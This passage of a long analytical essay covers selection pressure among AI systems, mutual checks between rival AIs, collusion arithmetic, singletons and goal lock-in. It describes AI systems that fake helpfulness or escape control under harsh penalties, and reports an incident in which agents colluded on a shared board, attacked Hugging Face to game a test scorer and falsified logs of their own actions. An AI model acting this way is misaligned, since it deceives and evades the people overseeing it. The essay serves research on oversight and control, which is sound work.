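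Growth can have a similar effect without any new technology. If humans can restore only a fixed number of instances, the help available to each one shrinks as the AI population grows. Alignment eventually disappears for good if the population can keep growing without human help, but it may return if shocks keep cutting the population back. This mechanism is plausible when restoring instances takes staff time or spare hardware, but not when it takes only a software patch, which can repair every copy at once.

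Humans might also stop distinguishing between aligned and self-directed systems, because checking what an AI system has done takes effort and people who don't check may get the same benefits. Suppose careful people are 95% accurate at telling the two apart when choosing which systems to restore, and everyone else restores systems indiscriminately. In the 5% case, even with no autonomous restoration, selection favours alignment only if more than about 54% of people are careful. Below that level, careful people get nothing for their effort. Carefulness can spread once it is common enough if careful people keep enough of the benefit for themselves, but it always dies out if everyone benefits equally.

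Lo and Zhao treat carefulness as a trait that people inherit, so these changes would take human generations. Companies could face the same problem within a few years, because a company that pays for thorough audits has higher costs than a rival that relies on other companies' audits. Regulators can make all companies pay for thorough audits, but the humans in the model have no regulators.

### Enough alignment for humans to survive

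Competition may favour some alignment but too little to keep humans alive. In the model, the human population's growth rate is

γ + Λ[fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋],

where γ is its growth without AI, β₊ measures the benefit from aligned activity, β₋ measures the harm from self-directed activity, and Λ grows as AI becomes more abundant relative to humans. If Λ can grow without limit, AI's overall effect on humans has to be positive, which requires

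f > β₋/(β₊ + β₋).

If aligned activity does twice as much good as self-directed activity does harm, the required aligned share is one third. Insurance alone can't produce that share in a population where shocks come in 2% of generations and alignment carries a 10% penalty, because the aligned share there is at most 20%.

Early signs that AIs are staying aligned could be misleading. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which penalties and rewards produced a highly aligned AI population and then stopped. Over the next 50 AI generations, about one human generation, the average aligned share stayed at 87% or more. But selection was slowly moving the three populations towards aligned shares of 48%, 38% and 20%.

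AI systems' complete dependence on humans gives humans some protection even when alignment is too low. If AI systems can't recover without human help, a shrinking human population leaves them more vulnerable to shocks. The AI population then shrinks, its harmful influence falls, and humans don't die out. Boudry makes a similar point about parasites and hosts.

With enough autonomy, an AI population can keep growing as humans decline, and chance can determine the outcome. In one set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting point, alignment reached the required level within ten human generations in 52% of runs. In the example that went well for humans, five shocks in the first human generation slowed AI growth, which gave the human population time to grow and restore more systems. The example that went badly had only one early shock.

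Lo and Zhao also tested 400,000 combinations of parameters. Selection produced the required aligned share in 2.4% of them when humans provided only restoration, and in 36.4% when humans also gave rewards of 20% in normal generations. More favourable ranges for shocks, costs, targeting and the required share raised the 2.4% figure to 99.7%. Selection favoured no alignment in about 92% of the original combinations, and in 95% when AI systems also had autonomous restoration equal to a tenth of human restoration. These percentages show how strongly the model's results depend on its inputs. They are not probabilities of human survival, because nobody knows which combinations are realistic.

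### When harsh penalties reward pretending

Humans can also limit the copying of AI systems they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao consider four types of system under such a policy. Self-directed systems ignore human wishes, compliant systems actually help, displaying systems use resources to look helpful, and escaping systems use resources to copy themselves outside human control. Suppose compliance reduces a system's growth by 10%, display by 15% and escape by 20%. Suppose also that evaluators misjudge self-directed and compliant systems 10% of the time, while displaying and escaping systems always avoid the limit on copying. The table shows each type's growth as a fraction of what it would be without these reductions or the limit.

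| Penalty (share of copies lost) | Self-directed | Compliant | Displaying | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Selection favours compliance only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A smaller penalty doesn't make up for what systems lose by helping, while a larger one does too much damage to compliant systems that evaluators misjudge, so pretending becomes the better strategy.

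The penalty has an upper limit only because of false accusations. If evaluators made mistakes only 5% of the time, no penalty would be too harsh in this example. But if looking helpful took less effort than being helpful, no penalty could make compliant agents the most successful type. Pretending may well be easier for tasks such as writing a reassuring safety report, and people would then have to make pretending harder rather than increase the penalty.

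Enforcement also requires people who can judge AI systems without relying on them. In a simple extension of the model, the share of people who stay independent equals the chance of a serious AI failure per human generation divided by the cost of staying independent. If failures occur in 3% of human generations and independence costs 30%, only 10% of people remain independent. This share falls as AI becomes more reliable, so reliability can weaken human control as well as the insurance motive. Companies may similarly lose the staff who can check an AI system's work.

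### Which assumptions matter most?

The worked example realistically assumes that copies of a model can fail together, that AI systems currently need people to repair them, and that evaluators make mistakes. Its shocks are less realistic, because they leave no copies of an instance unless humans restore it, whereas a model's weights usually survive an ordinary outage on a backup.

A company's decision to withdraw a model is closer to what the equations describe, but companies don't withdraw models at random. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. If misbehaviour makes a shutdown more likely, aligned systems have an advantage that the basic model leaves out.

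People may also be unable to target their help as precisely as the model requires. Because copies share weights, repairing those weights brings back the aligned and self-directed copies together. Humans would then have to decide whether to restore the whole lineage, and if they refused, having some aligned copies would not protect it.

The insurance argument also depends on instances acting independently. If they all act alike in each generation, a lineage can't be half aligned, and selection favours either full alignment or none. In the 5% case, acting alike lowers the maximum h_A/h_H from 53% to about 16% and raises the minimum targeting accuracy from 74% to about 88%. But a lineage within these stricter limits would be fully aligned. AI agents can coordinate, as hundreds did in the Hugging Face attack, so neither fully independent nor identical action describes them well.

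The predictions about human survival also assume that self-directed activity harms people. If systems that put everything into copying themselves merely ignored people, the required aligned share would be zero or less. Harm is plausible when AI and humans need the same land or electricity, but the model assumes this harm without explaining how it would happen.

The model also defines alignment as something that reduces the number of copies made of an AI system. But much of what people want from AI makes it more popular, so competition should favour those traits without any insurance. The model applies best to protections that customers don't pay for, such as avoiding harm to outsiders.

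The most useful new data for several of these questions would be a record of failures that affected many AI instances at once, including who restored which systems and why. Lo and Zhao say they lack such a record for estimating p. Payment data could show whether customers reward AI systems for helping people other than the customers themselves.

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes assessing five conditions that would allow a group of agents to evolve: whether the agents can create new instances, pass on changes, generate variation and reach outside resources, and whether they face selection. It also recommends that developers record the ancestry of prompts, memories, tools and model variants. These records could show whether versions that hide their behaviour leave more successors than those that don't.

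Developers could also measure autonomous restoration directly by shutting down a group of agents in an isolated test environment, giving them no human help, and counting how many resume work. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether h_A was rising, well before any system could survive entirely without people.

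## Would rival AI systems keep one another in check?

As AI systems come to need people less, people will be less able to restrain them by withholding what they need. Other AI systems may then become the main check on any one system. A system that tried to seize a country's power grid, for example, would threaten every other system that runs on it. Some writers think this rivalry could also protect people, even from AI systems that no person could outwit.

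### The case for mutual restraint

In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, the science-fiction writer David Brin argues that only rivalry among people of similar power has ever kept powerful people in check, as when lawyers face other lawyers in court. He expects that people will soon be too slow to catch an AI system that cheats, but that other AI systems will be fast enough. He would therefore reward AI systems for reporting one another, perhaps with extra memory or processing power.

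Rewards need distinct recipients, and Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, would prefer AI systems to be separate individuals "of relatively equal competitive strength". He complains that people usually imagine AI as a corporate slave, an ever-expanding blob or a single all-powerful machine. Under his proposal, each system would have a registered name and keep a core file on a particular computer, although most of its work could happen elsewhere. Anyone could check for a registration and refuse to do business with a system that lacked one. Brin admits that he doesn't know whether this would work.

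Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, would rather not create such individuals. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts part of his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he suggests dividing large tasks among many systems. Some would compete to propose plans, and others would compete to find flaws in them. People would choose a plan, and other systems would carry it out and monitor the work. Nobody would have to trust any one system, as long as the others were likely to expose a deception.

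In *Prefer Law To Values*, the economist Robin Hanson relies on law to protect humans living among vastly more capable robots, a situation he compares to retiring abroad. Retirees have little work to offer, so they should care less about whether the locals share their values than about whether the locals respect their property. If robots keep the peace with humans under the same law that they use among themselves, humans could live comfortably on what they own. One weakness of the comparison is that young people have a selfish reason to protect retirees, because they expect to retire one day, whereas no AI system expects to become human.

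*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, an essay on LessWrong, explains how a law protecting the weak could last without goodwill. In effect, a very large group promises in advance to defend any member whom others attack. To rob the weakest members, conspirators would need the support of more than half of the group, weighted by power, and anyone they approached might report them. They would also have to worry about setting a precedent, since some of them could be the next victims. On this account, humans could be safe with very little power of their own if enough powerful agents upheld the law.

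Compassion might help keep legal systems stable today. The essay's guess is that it contributes little, but this is hard to check because every legal system so far has consisted of humans.

### Would the watchers collude?

The standard objection is that AI systems much smarter than people would see that they could all do better by cooperating than by informing on one another. They would then find a way to cooperate despite any arrangement people had made to stop them.

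Drexler replies that how easily AI systems can collude depends on how they are set up, even if they are very intelligent. Collusion is easiest among a few similar actors who communicate freely, deal with one another repeatedly and don't need everyone's help. It is much harder among many different actors with opposed aims and few ways to communicate, especially if any one of them can ruin the plan. Developers often have practical reasons to prefer the second setup, since varied critics are also better at catching ordinary mistakes.

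Suppose a plot fails if even one of n systems reports it, and each system has a probability r of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is

(1 − r)^n.

If twenty systems each have a 10% chance of reporting a plot and decide independently, the plot stays secret about 12% of the time. If the twenty are copies of one model and always decide alike, it stays secret 90% of the time. With five different models and four copies of each, it stays secret about 59% of the time. The chance of exposure therefore depends on how many models decide independently, and adding copies of the same model doesn't raise it.

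Even models from different companies may not be fully independent, because developers train them on much of the same text and borrow one another's methods. As a precaution, developers can treat all copies of a model as a single witness and keep them from exchanging information. They can also restart a copy from a saved point, change the evidence it sees and check whether its account changes. Preventing communication may not be enough, though, since the pricing agents in Tian's experiment kept prices high without talking.

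Drexler has also responded to the objection that splitting AI into separate services either makes it useless or leaves one service capable enough to be dangerous. He says his argument about collusion doesn't limit how intelligent each system can be.

Drexler's remedy conflicts with Brin's. Brin wants AI systems to have lasting identities so that others can hold them to account. But a lasting identity also lets a system return favours and punish informers, which makes collusion easier. Drexler would use systems that answer each question with no memory of earlier ones. That is practical for checking a design, but many customers want agents that remember earlier work and work for days.

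### What the Hugging Face incident shows

AI agents have already cooperated on a large scale against their developer's wishes. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

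OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and intended to keep them isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks and aimed to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

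The table compares the incident with Drexler's conditions.

| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | In the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Few | Many | About 1,200 on the message board |
| Effect of those who refuse | The rest can succeed anyway | One can ruin the plan | The attack didn't need everyone |
| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | About 95% ran on one internal OpenAI model, and most wanted to fool the same scorer |
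| Communication | Free | Limited | A board that all of them could read and write on |
| Dealings | Repeated and visible | One-off and hard to observe | Several days of public messages |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Extensive | Little | Agents pooled what they learned about the test |

The number of agents was the only factor that should have made collusion harder, so the incident fits Drexler's account fairly well. It also suggests that relying on isolation is risky. OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and by 8 July agents in the new round of tests had set up new ones.

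Some of the agents' behaviour counts against proposals that depend on rivalry. Wijk and colleagues found that agents sometimes ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Wijk and colleagues also describe an agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, but its refusal couldn't stop the hundreds of others.

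Lasting identities helped the agents cooperate. They chose names and assigned one another work. After some cases of impersonation, they began signing messages cryptographically, and at least 19 agents published keys for this purpose. Brin wants AI systems to have verifiable names so that they can police one another, but the same names can help them decide whom to trust when they plot together.

The incident doesn't show that rival AI systems would collude, because these agents were hardly rivals. They came from one company, and the test rewarded them for breaking into a target rather than for exposing one another. The remaining 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so cooperation extended beyond copies of a single model. OpenAI had also trained its agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain part of what happened. The agents weren't trying to take control from people. The 1,200 were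 also a small minority of the agents in the test, so we can't infer from the incident how often agents collude.

The investigation depended on AI systems checking other AI systems. The records were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. The model made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. They could not rule out that it had lied to them. Since some of the attackers ran on the same model, a model from another company would have been a more independent check.

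Researchers could better test Brin's and Drexler's ideas by putting agents from several companies in a shared environment, giving them a chance to cheat together, and rewarding those that report the cheating. They could then vary the reward and the number of different models to see when the first report arrives.

### Would a balance among AI systems include people?

AI systems could keep one another in check without protecting anyone else. Rivalry between European empires seldom protected the people whose land they competed for. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, the powers agreed on rules for claiming land in Africa, and no African ruler took part. Agreeing on how to divide the continent was easier for the empires than fighting over it. By 1914, only Ethiopia and Liberia were still independent.

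Rivalry between stronger powers sometimes helped a weaker one. In the eighteenth century, the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, preserved some of their freedom by dealing with both Britain and France, since each wanted their support. Their position became much worse after France lost its North American territory in 1763. Siam stayed independent partly because Britain and France found it useful to have a buffer between their colonies, although it had to give up land to both.

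These cases suggest that rivalry protects a weaker party as long as the rivals need that party and neither has won. People start from a stronger position than the Haudenosaunee did, because they build the AI systems, own the power stations and write the laws. An AI system that wanted an advantage over its rivals might therefore seek human allies. But this protection weakens as AI systems learn to supply themselves, just as the insurance motive does in Lo and Zhao's model.

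Hanson would avoid dividing humans and AI systems into two sides. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he recommends that humans and robots live mixed together, so that many alliances include both, and that the same institutions keep the peace for everyone. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* argues that if an obvious line separates humans from AI systems, the AI systems may not need to plot, because each could expect the others to take the AI side and act on that expectation. With such a line, robbing humans would also set a less alarming precedent, because it would look like a special case. The essay therefore favours a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures, and warns against separate laws for each group. Brin's registry could create an obvious line between the two if only AI systems had to register.

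Current law already treats AI systems differently from humans, since AI systems can't own property. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that this would leave humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do better by permanently disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other did, even though both would lose heavily from the conflict. They propose giving AI systems some of the rights that companies have, including the rights to make contracts and hold property.

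These rights would raise T, what an agent gains from peaceful dealings, in the earlier condition for it to stay peaceful, T > S − C. An AI system with savings would also have more to lose in a war. But it could spend those savings on chips or weapons, so the same rights might help one system become too powerful for the others to restrain.

### When does a balance hold?

A commenter on *Prefer Law To Values* objects that shared law protects people only if it also prevents anyone from centralising power. The essay on LessWrong also accepts that an agent more powerful than everyone else combined can ignore the law. A balance of power therefore requires rivals of similar capability, and they must also be able to see attacks coming and stop them without using too many resources.

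Suppose there are n AI systems with equal resources, m of them attack together, and stopping an attack takes k times the resources that the attackers use. If all the others resist, they can stop the attack when

n − m > km.

With twenty systems, the defenders can stop up to nine attackers if defence takes the same resources as attack (k = 1), three if it takes four times as much, and one if it takes nine times as much. A single attacker with five times the resources of each of its nineteen rivals would succeed once k reached 3.8. These figures overstate the defenders' strength, because each defender would rather leave the work to the others.

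The value of k depends on the type of attack. A single software patch can protect millions of computers, so k may be low for some cyberattacks. For an engineered disease, k could be very high, because releasing a pathogen might cost far less than vaccinating or isolating everyone at risk. A balance that worked against hacking might therefore fail against biological weapons.

Detecting attacks may be the hardest condition to meet. The agents in the Hugging Face incident worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found falsifications in about 7% of the records they examined. All of these were small, obvious tests. But the agents had started this work within days of making contact, and better falsifications would have been harder to find.

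Brin's rewards could also undermine the equality that his proposal needs. If each successful report increased a system's processing power by 10%, a system that made one more report per month than its rivals would have about three times their processing power after a year. The rewards would also give systems a reason to invent or provoke offences. Rewarding informers with something that doesn't make them more powerful would avoid the inequality, but it is unclear what an AI system would want for its own sake.

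### How close are the leading AI systems?

No developer's lead currently seems to last long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a capabilities index. The developer in first place on this index changes often, and the best open models trail the best closed ones by months rather than years.

This is fairly good evidence that the leading models are similar in capability, but weaker evidence that their owners are similar in power, since a company that can run ten times as many copies of an equally good model can do far more. The index also can't rank models that nobody outside a company has tested. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

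A lead of a few months may not be enough to defeat rivals today, but it could matter much more if AI systems speed up AI research. Suppose a developer's rate of progress triples once its models reach a certain level, and a rival's models reach that level four months later. By then, the leader will have made a further year's worth of progress at its old pace. If the rival's rate then triples too, it will stay four months behind, but the gap in capability will be three times as large as before.

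The gap between the leader and its rivals might not widen this much. Rivals can copy published methods, hire the leader's staff or train their own models on the answers its models give. Research may also depend on experiments that need scarce chips and time, however quickly AI systems come up with ideas. But if the leader kept its best model for its own research, rivals would have less to copy. And if its lead grew until it could defeat all of them together, they could no longer keep it in check.

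Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes distributing data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. This would make it harder for one party to get far ahead. Wide access would also give more parties the means to attack. That risk would be greatest for abilities such as designing pathogens, with which a single attacker could do enormous harm, and smallest where attacks are easy to defend against.

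## Could a single dominant AI escape selection?

An AI system that could defeat all its rivals combined would no longer have to keep up with them. Natural selection between agents requires at least two agents that leave different numbers of copies, so if only one remained, no faster-growing competitor could replace it, however it spent its resources.

### What a singleton is and what it needs

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that a singleton could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence or supremacy. It could also control the main features of its territory, such as taxes and the division of land.

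A singleton could be an AI, a dictatorship or a democratic world republic. A moral code might also qualify if everyone adopted it because its followers treated one another better. A singleton can also contain many agents with their own goals. Companies in a world republic could still compete and go bankrupt, so selection would continue below the top level, but the singleton could change which companies succeed, much as a breeder chooses which animals reproduce. Bostrom calls this reshaping the fitness function.

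Bostrom thinks a singleton could form if one agency gained a decisive lead in AI and used it to stop others catching up. He considers it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form one, partly because people have moved from bands to chiefdoms, states and international organisations. This trend is weak evidence, because the number of independent states rose sharply in the twentieth century as empires broke up, and no world government has ever existed.

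A dominant AI would need a lasting lead to escape selection, because new competitors could appear later. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) says that a dominant institution would have to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating an institution of similar strength, or leaving to settle empty parts of space. Settlers beyond the institution's reach could grow into a rival, and selection between agents would begin again.

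Freedom from competition also removes a way of correcting mistakes. Bostrom points out that a badly run state may lose people to its neighbours, copy their methods or be invaded. A badly run singleton could not be corrected in these ways because it would have no neighbours.

### The Price equation

Even without rivals, a single dominant AI would probably run many copies of itself, and those copies would form a population. George Price's 1970 equation shows when selection can change such a population.

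Let zᵢ be the value of some trait in system i, such as the share of its computing time that it spends on copying itself. Let wᵢ be the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ the average number for the whole population. Let Δzᵢ be the difference between the average trait of its copies and its own. The change in the population's average trait over one generation is then

Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ/w̄, zᵢ) + E[(wᵢ/w̄) Δzᵢ].

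The first term measures selection. It is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, and it is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term measures how much the trait changes between a system and its copies, averaged over the population with more weight on systems that leave more copies.

Suppose 1% of a singleton's copies have a flaw that makes them leave 10% more successors than the rest. If z is 1 for flawed copies and 0 for the others, the covariance between z and the relative number of successors is about 0.001, so the flawed share rises from 1% to about 1.1% in one generation. If all the copies are identical, z is the same for every copy and the covariance is exactly zero, even if some copies happen to leave more successors than others.

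But the second term can still change the population. If every copy receives the same faulty update, the average trait shifts without any selection. So a singleton that escaped selection could still end up with different goals.

### How much variation does selection need?

Some writers have argued that selection will last as long as things copy themselves and compete for limited resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that the important question is how much selection there will be. Companies compete, die and sometimes create spin-offs, but a spin-off inherits little of its parent's character. If the resemblance fades after four generations, selection can't build on changes older than that. DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million letters per generation, so a useful gene can last long enough to spread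 and for other genes to build on it.

Yudkowsky lists conditions that together would let selection produce complex adaptations. A singleton could weaken each of them among its own copies.

| Condition | How a singleton could weaken it |
|---|---|
| Systems copy themselves | Run fewer systems for longer |
| Their characteristics vary substantially | Make exact copies |
| Some leave many more copies than others | Fix the number of copies each system can leave |
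| The same characteristics keep leading to more copies | Decide where to add copies without regard to how existing ones behave |
| Characteristics persist accurately over many generations | Make each new copy from a stored original |
| New systems often replace much of the population | Repair systems instead of replacing them |
| All this continues for many generations | Restart every system from the original at intervals |

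His own example is a microscopic machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds. A tiny assembly error, which its copies inherit, lets one machine copy itself in 999.99999 seconds. By the earlier formula for how an advantage spreads, the faster type would need about 1.3 billion generations, or 42,000 years, to go from 1% to 99% of the population. But if every machine kept copying itself, a single machine would have more descendants than atoms in the visible universe after about 266 doublings, or three days. Growth would stop long before selection had made a noticeable difference.

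Yudkowsky also mentions a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt the machines' instructions so that changing one bit scrambles everything. An error would then almost always produce a machine that didn't work, rather than one that worked slightly differently.

These arguments are strongest against the gradual evolution of something complicated. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post describes a simpler danger, in which an error breaks the circuit that makes a machine stop copying itself. One step of selection is then enough to produce a disaster. A singleton would therefore have to guard most carefully against small errors that remove a limit on copying.

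### Copying without errors

Digital storage can make accidental errors extremely rare. Imagine that an AI keeps its goals in three copies, and that each bit in each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. A repair program compares the copies and keeps whichever value at least two of them share. It gets a bit wrong only if two or three copies have the same error. With p = 10⁻⁶, the probability of this is

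3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹²,

or about three in a trillion.

For a large model, three copies still might not be enough. If its weights take up 10 trillion bits, about 30 of them would be wrong after each repair. With five copies, the failure rate per bit falls to about 10p³, or one in 10¹⁷, and a repair would leave the whole model free of errors about 9,999 times in 10,000. Repairs also have to be frequent. If errors accumulate for ten times as long, p becomes ten times as large, and a three-copy vote fails about a hundred times as often.

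All this assumes that errors are independent. If a bug in the copying software has a one-in-a-billion chance of changing the same bit in every copy, it will cause over 300 times as many failures as independent errors do in the three-copy case. Adding more copies won't prevent these failures, but using separately written copying programs might, as long as they don't contain the same mistake.

The calculation also omits deliberate changes. A hacker could alter most of the copies, or the repair program itself. The AI could rewrite its own goals because it had come to prefer different ones. If the original goals contained a mistake, the repair program would preserve it.

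### The case that goals could last

Finnveden and colleagues argue that advanced AI could allow an institution to pursue the same goals for as long as usable resources last. The institution would need AGI systems that reliably shared its goals. It could keep copies of those systems, and of the information needed to rebuild, across the Earth and later on other planets, so that only a global disaster could destroy them all.

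The largest natural disasters threaten civilisation mainly by filling the air with enough dust to block sunlight for a few years. A well-prepared AI civilisation could use energy that didn't depend on the Sun. An institution that already dominated the economy could also build enough loyal AI systems to far outnumber everyone else, which would make it easy to watch for threats. Their best guess is that such an institution could stay dominant unless it met a more powerful alien civilisation.

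Finnveden and colleagues claim only that an institution with permanently fixed goals is feasible. They acknowledge that almost nobody may want one, since people who changed their minds could not change its goals.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, restates and extends their argument. An AI's weights change as it learns, so it may drift away from its original goals. One remedy is to reload the original AI occasionally and have it check the current ones. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. But the original AI might have trouble judging successors that knew far more than it did, just as Madison might not understand a dispute about encryption even though he would know exactly what he had meant in 1787.

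MacAskill adds that rulers wouldn't need permanent security at the start, because they could use ten secure years to prepare for the next twenty, and those twenty to prepare for the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period is twice as long as the one before and rulers have a 10% chance of losing control in each, they have about a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, or roughly 10,000 years, and no chance of lasting forever. If the risk starts at 10% but halves every period, their chance of lasting forever is about 81%. The argument therefore depends on rulers steadily reducing the risk per period even as the periods get longer, which no government has come close to doing.

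Finnveden later changed what he meant by lock-in. In the 2022 paper, a feature of the world was locked in once people could be much more certain how it would eventually turn out. In a 2023 interview quoted in *What is lock in*, he required that the feature very probably last for a very long time. An AI whose goals changed along a predictable path could meet the first definition but not the second.

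Robin Hanson doubts that long life would produce stable goals. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a critique of an earlier book by MacAskill, he observes that cities and nations can last almost indefinitely while their values change a great deal. He adds that software doesn't age but "consistently rots". Error correction answers only part of this objection, because old programs usually stop working when the machines and programs around them change, even if their own code is intact. A singleton could preserve old machines to run its original AI, but it couldn't keep the rest of the world unchanged while pursuing ambitious goals.

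Current AI agents also drift without any change to their weights. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) argues that language models rebuild their objectives from the latest prompt instead of keeping earlier commitments. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes agents that gradually stray from their instructions during long tasks, more often by failing to act than by acting wrongly. For example, an investment agent told to return to a carbon-neutral goal may fail to sell its shares in polluting companies. Reminding the agent of its goal can help. Later agents may not have this problem, but it shows that copying a model perfectly doesn't guarantee stable behaviour.

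### Can one mind stay unified?

*God Hates Singletons*, an essay in the magazine Palladium, argues that no mind or government can keep its goals and remain a single agent while it transforms the world. Its first reason is that success changes what a goal means. Americans had a fairly clear idea of liberty in the eighteenth century, but the society they built on it made the idea much harder to apply. An AI that rapidly changed technology, and perhaps what counted as a person, would face this problem much more severely. It would have to revise its concepts, and it could not look up in a stored file which revision was faithful to the original.

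A singleton would also have to divide its work, because some questions can't be settled by thought alone. It might not know, for instance, whether to base its economy on something like industry or on self-replicating nanotechnology until it had built both on a large scale. Each project would need land, energy and staff, and its staff would have reasons to protect it from the other project. Armies and intelligence agencies behave this way even when they agree about their country's goals.

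States often hold their factions together by pointing to an outside enemy, but a singleton has none. According to Palladium, its factions would therefore try to gain independence from one another, and any war between them would destroy values that didn't help win it. A superintelligent dictator couldn't avoid this by making every decision itself, because the same conflicts would arise inside its mind.

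Palladium's final argument comes from mathematical logic. For about twenty years, MIRI looked for AI designs that would provably keep their goals as they improved themselves. One obstacle was Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system able to do ordinary arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. An AI deciding whether to approve a successor with the same reasoning system therefore couldn't prove in general that the successor's conclusions would be reliable. Palladium takes MIRI's failure as a sign that a stable, unified agent may be impossible.

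The mathematical argument is the least convincing of these. It rules out one kind of certainty, but a singleton could last a long time without a proof if its failure rate were very low. Engineers routinely rely on software that nobody has proved correct. A small research group's failure to find a design is also weak evidence that none exists.

The argument from factions is stronger, although unlike the members of human departments, the members of AI departments could all start as copies of the same AI, and the singleton could reset any that began to put their own department first. But resetting them would also erase what they had learned, and that learning might be the reason for having separate departments.

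The Hugging Face incident fits Palladium's view that parts of a mind unite to overcome outside resistance, but nobody knows whether the agents would have stayed united after winning.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives another reason to doubt that an AI could simply protect its goals. An animal's values are spread across many mechanisms in its body, and Heylighen expects a truly intelligent AI to need a similar variety of mechanisms. An exact copy would preserve the AI's values even if no one knew where they were, because it would preserve the whole system. But if learning changes many parts of the system at once, it will be hard to tell which changes have altered its goals.

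Unlike an AI with rivals, a singleton could stop improving itself without being overtaken. It could change its original design as little as possible and use slower but better-tested methods. However, it would probably have become dominant by improving quickly, so its goals would first have to survive the period when it had the least time to check each change.

### Cancer and selection inside an agent

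Cancer develops through selection among cells that would seem likely to cooperate. The cells of a human body come from a single fertilised egg and have almost identical DNA, and nearly all of them will leave no descendants after the body dies. But a cell that keeps dividing when it should stop leaves more copies than its neighbours, and selection favours its descendants even when this kills the body they depend on.

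Cancer usually results from several mutations, many of which disable limits on growth. It doesn't require complex new adaptations, so it can arise without meeting all of Yudkowsky's conditions. Bodies protect themselves by repairing DNA, making damaged cells destroy themselves and using the immune system to kill abnormal ones. A singleton could use similar defences, and its copying could be much more accurate than a cell's.

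Biology also suggests that good defences can protect a very large body. Elephants have far more cells than people but don't seem to get more cancer, perhaps partly because they have extra copies of a gene that suppresses tumours. But those defences evolved because elephants without them left fewer offspring. A singleton would not belong to a population in which better defences could spread, so it would have to design its own and survive any early failures.

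Differences in instructions could be enough for selection inside an AI, even without copying errors, as they were in the arithmetic market run by Pilgrim and colleagues. A singleton's departments could develop different memories and instructions while their weights stayed identical. If a central planner gives more computing power to departments that report good results, a department that exaggerates its results will grow, and the repair program would find no errors in its weights.

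Suppose such a department starts with 1% of the singleton's computing power and has a growth advantage of 0.1 per budget cycle. By the earlier formula, it would have 99% after about 92 cycles. If the singleton audits the department every ten cycles and cuts it back to 1% each time, its share never rises above about 2.7%. This works only if the auditors don't depend on the department's reports and haven't started to exaggerate in their own reports.

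A singleton could avoid this risk by fixing every department's budget, but it would lose a useful way of finding out which methods work. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might deliberately use evolutionary algorithms to create variety within itself. The singleton would then have to reward good results without rewarding departments that manipulate its measurements.

### Control over long distances

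Two data centres on opposite sides of the Earth can compare records several times a second. A signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars and more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. If a faulty system near that star copied itself and its numbers doubled every year, there would be about 360 times as many copies by the time a warning reached Earth and a reply came back.

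Each distant outpost could carry its own copy of the original AI and use it to check local systems without waiting for instructions. Error correction works as well there as on Earth, so distance alone needn't cause random changes in goals.

The harder case is an outpost that meets something the original AI never anticipated. It may fail if it can't adapt, but adapting may lead it to interpret its goals differently from other outposts, and years could pass before anyone else knew. Once two outposts differed in ways they passed on to the settlements they founded, the traits of whichever founded more settlements would become more common, and selection would begin again.

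## Does long competition force agents to give up their other goals?

If no singleton forms, or if one breaks up, competition among AI systems could continue for thousands of years. Over that time, agents that spend part of their income on art or on looking after people could fall so far behind that rivals with no such interests own almost everything.

### All work and no fun

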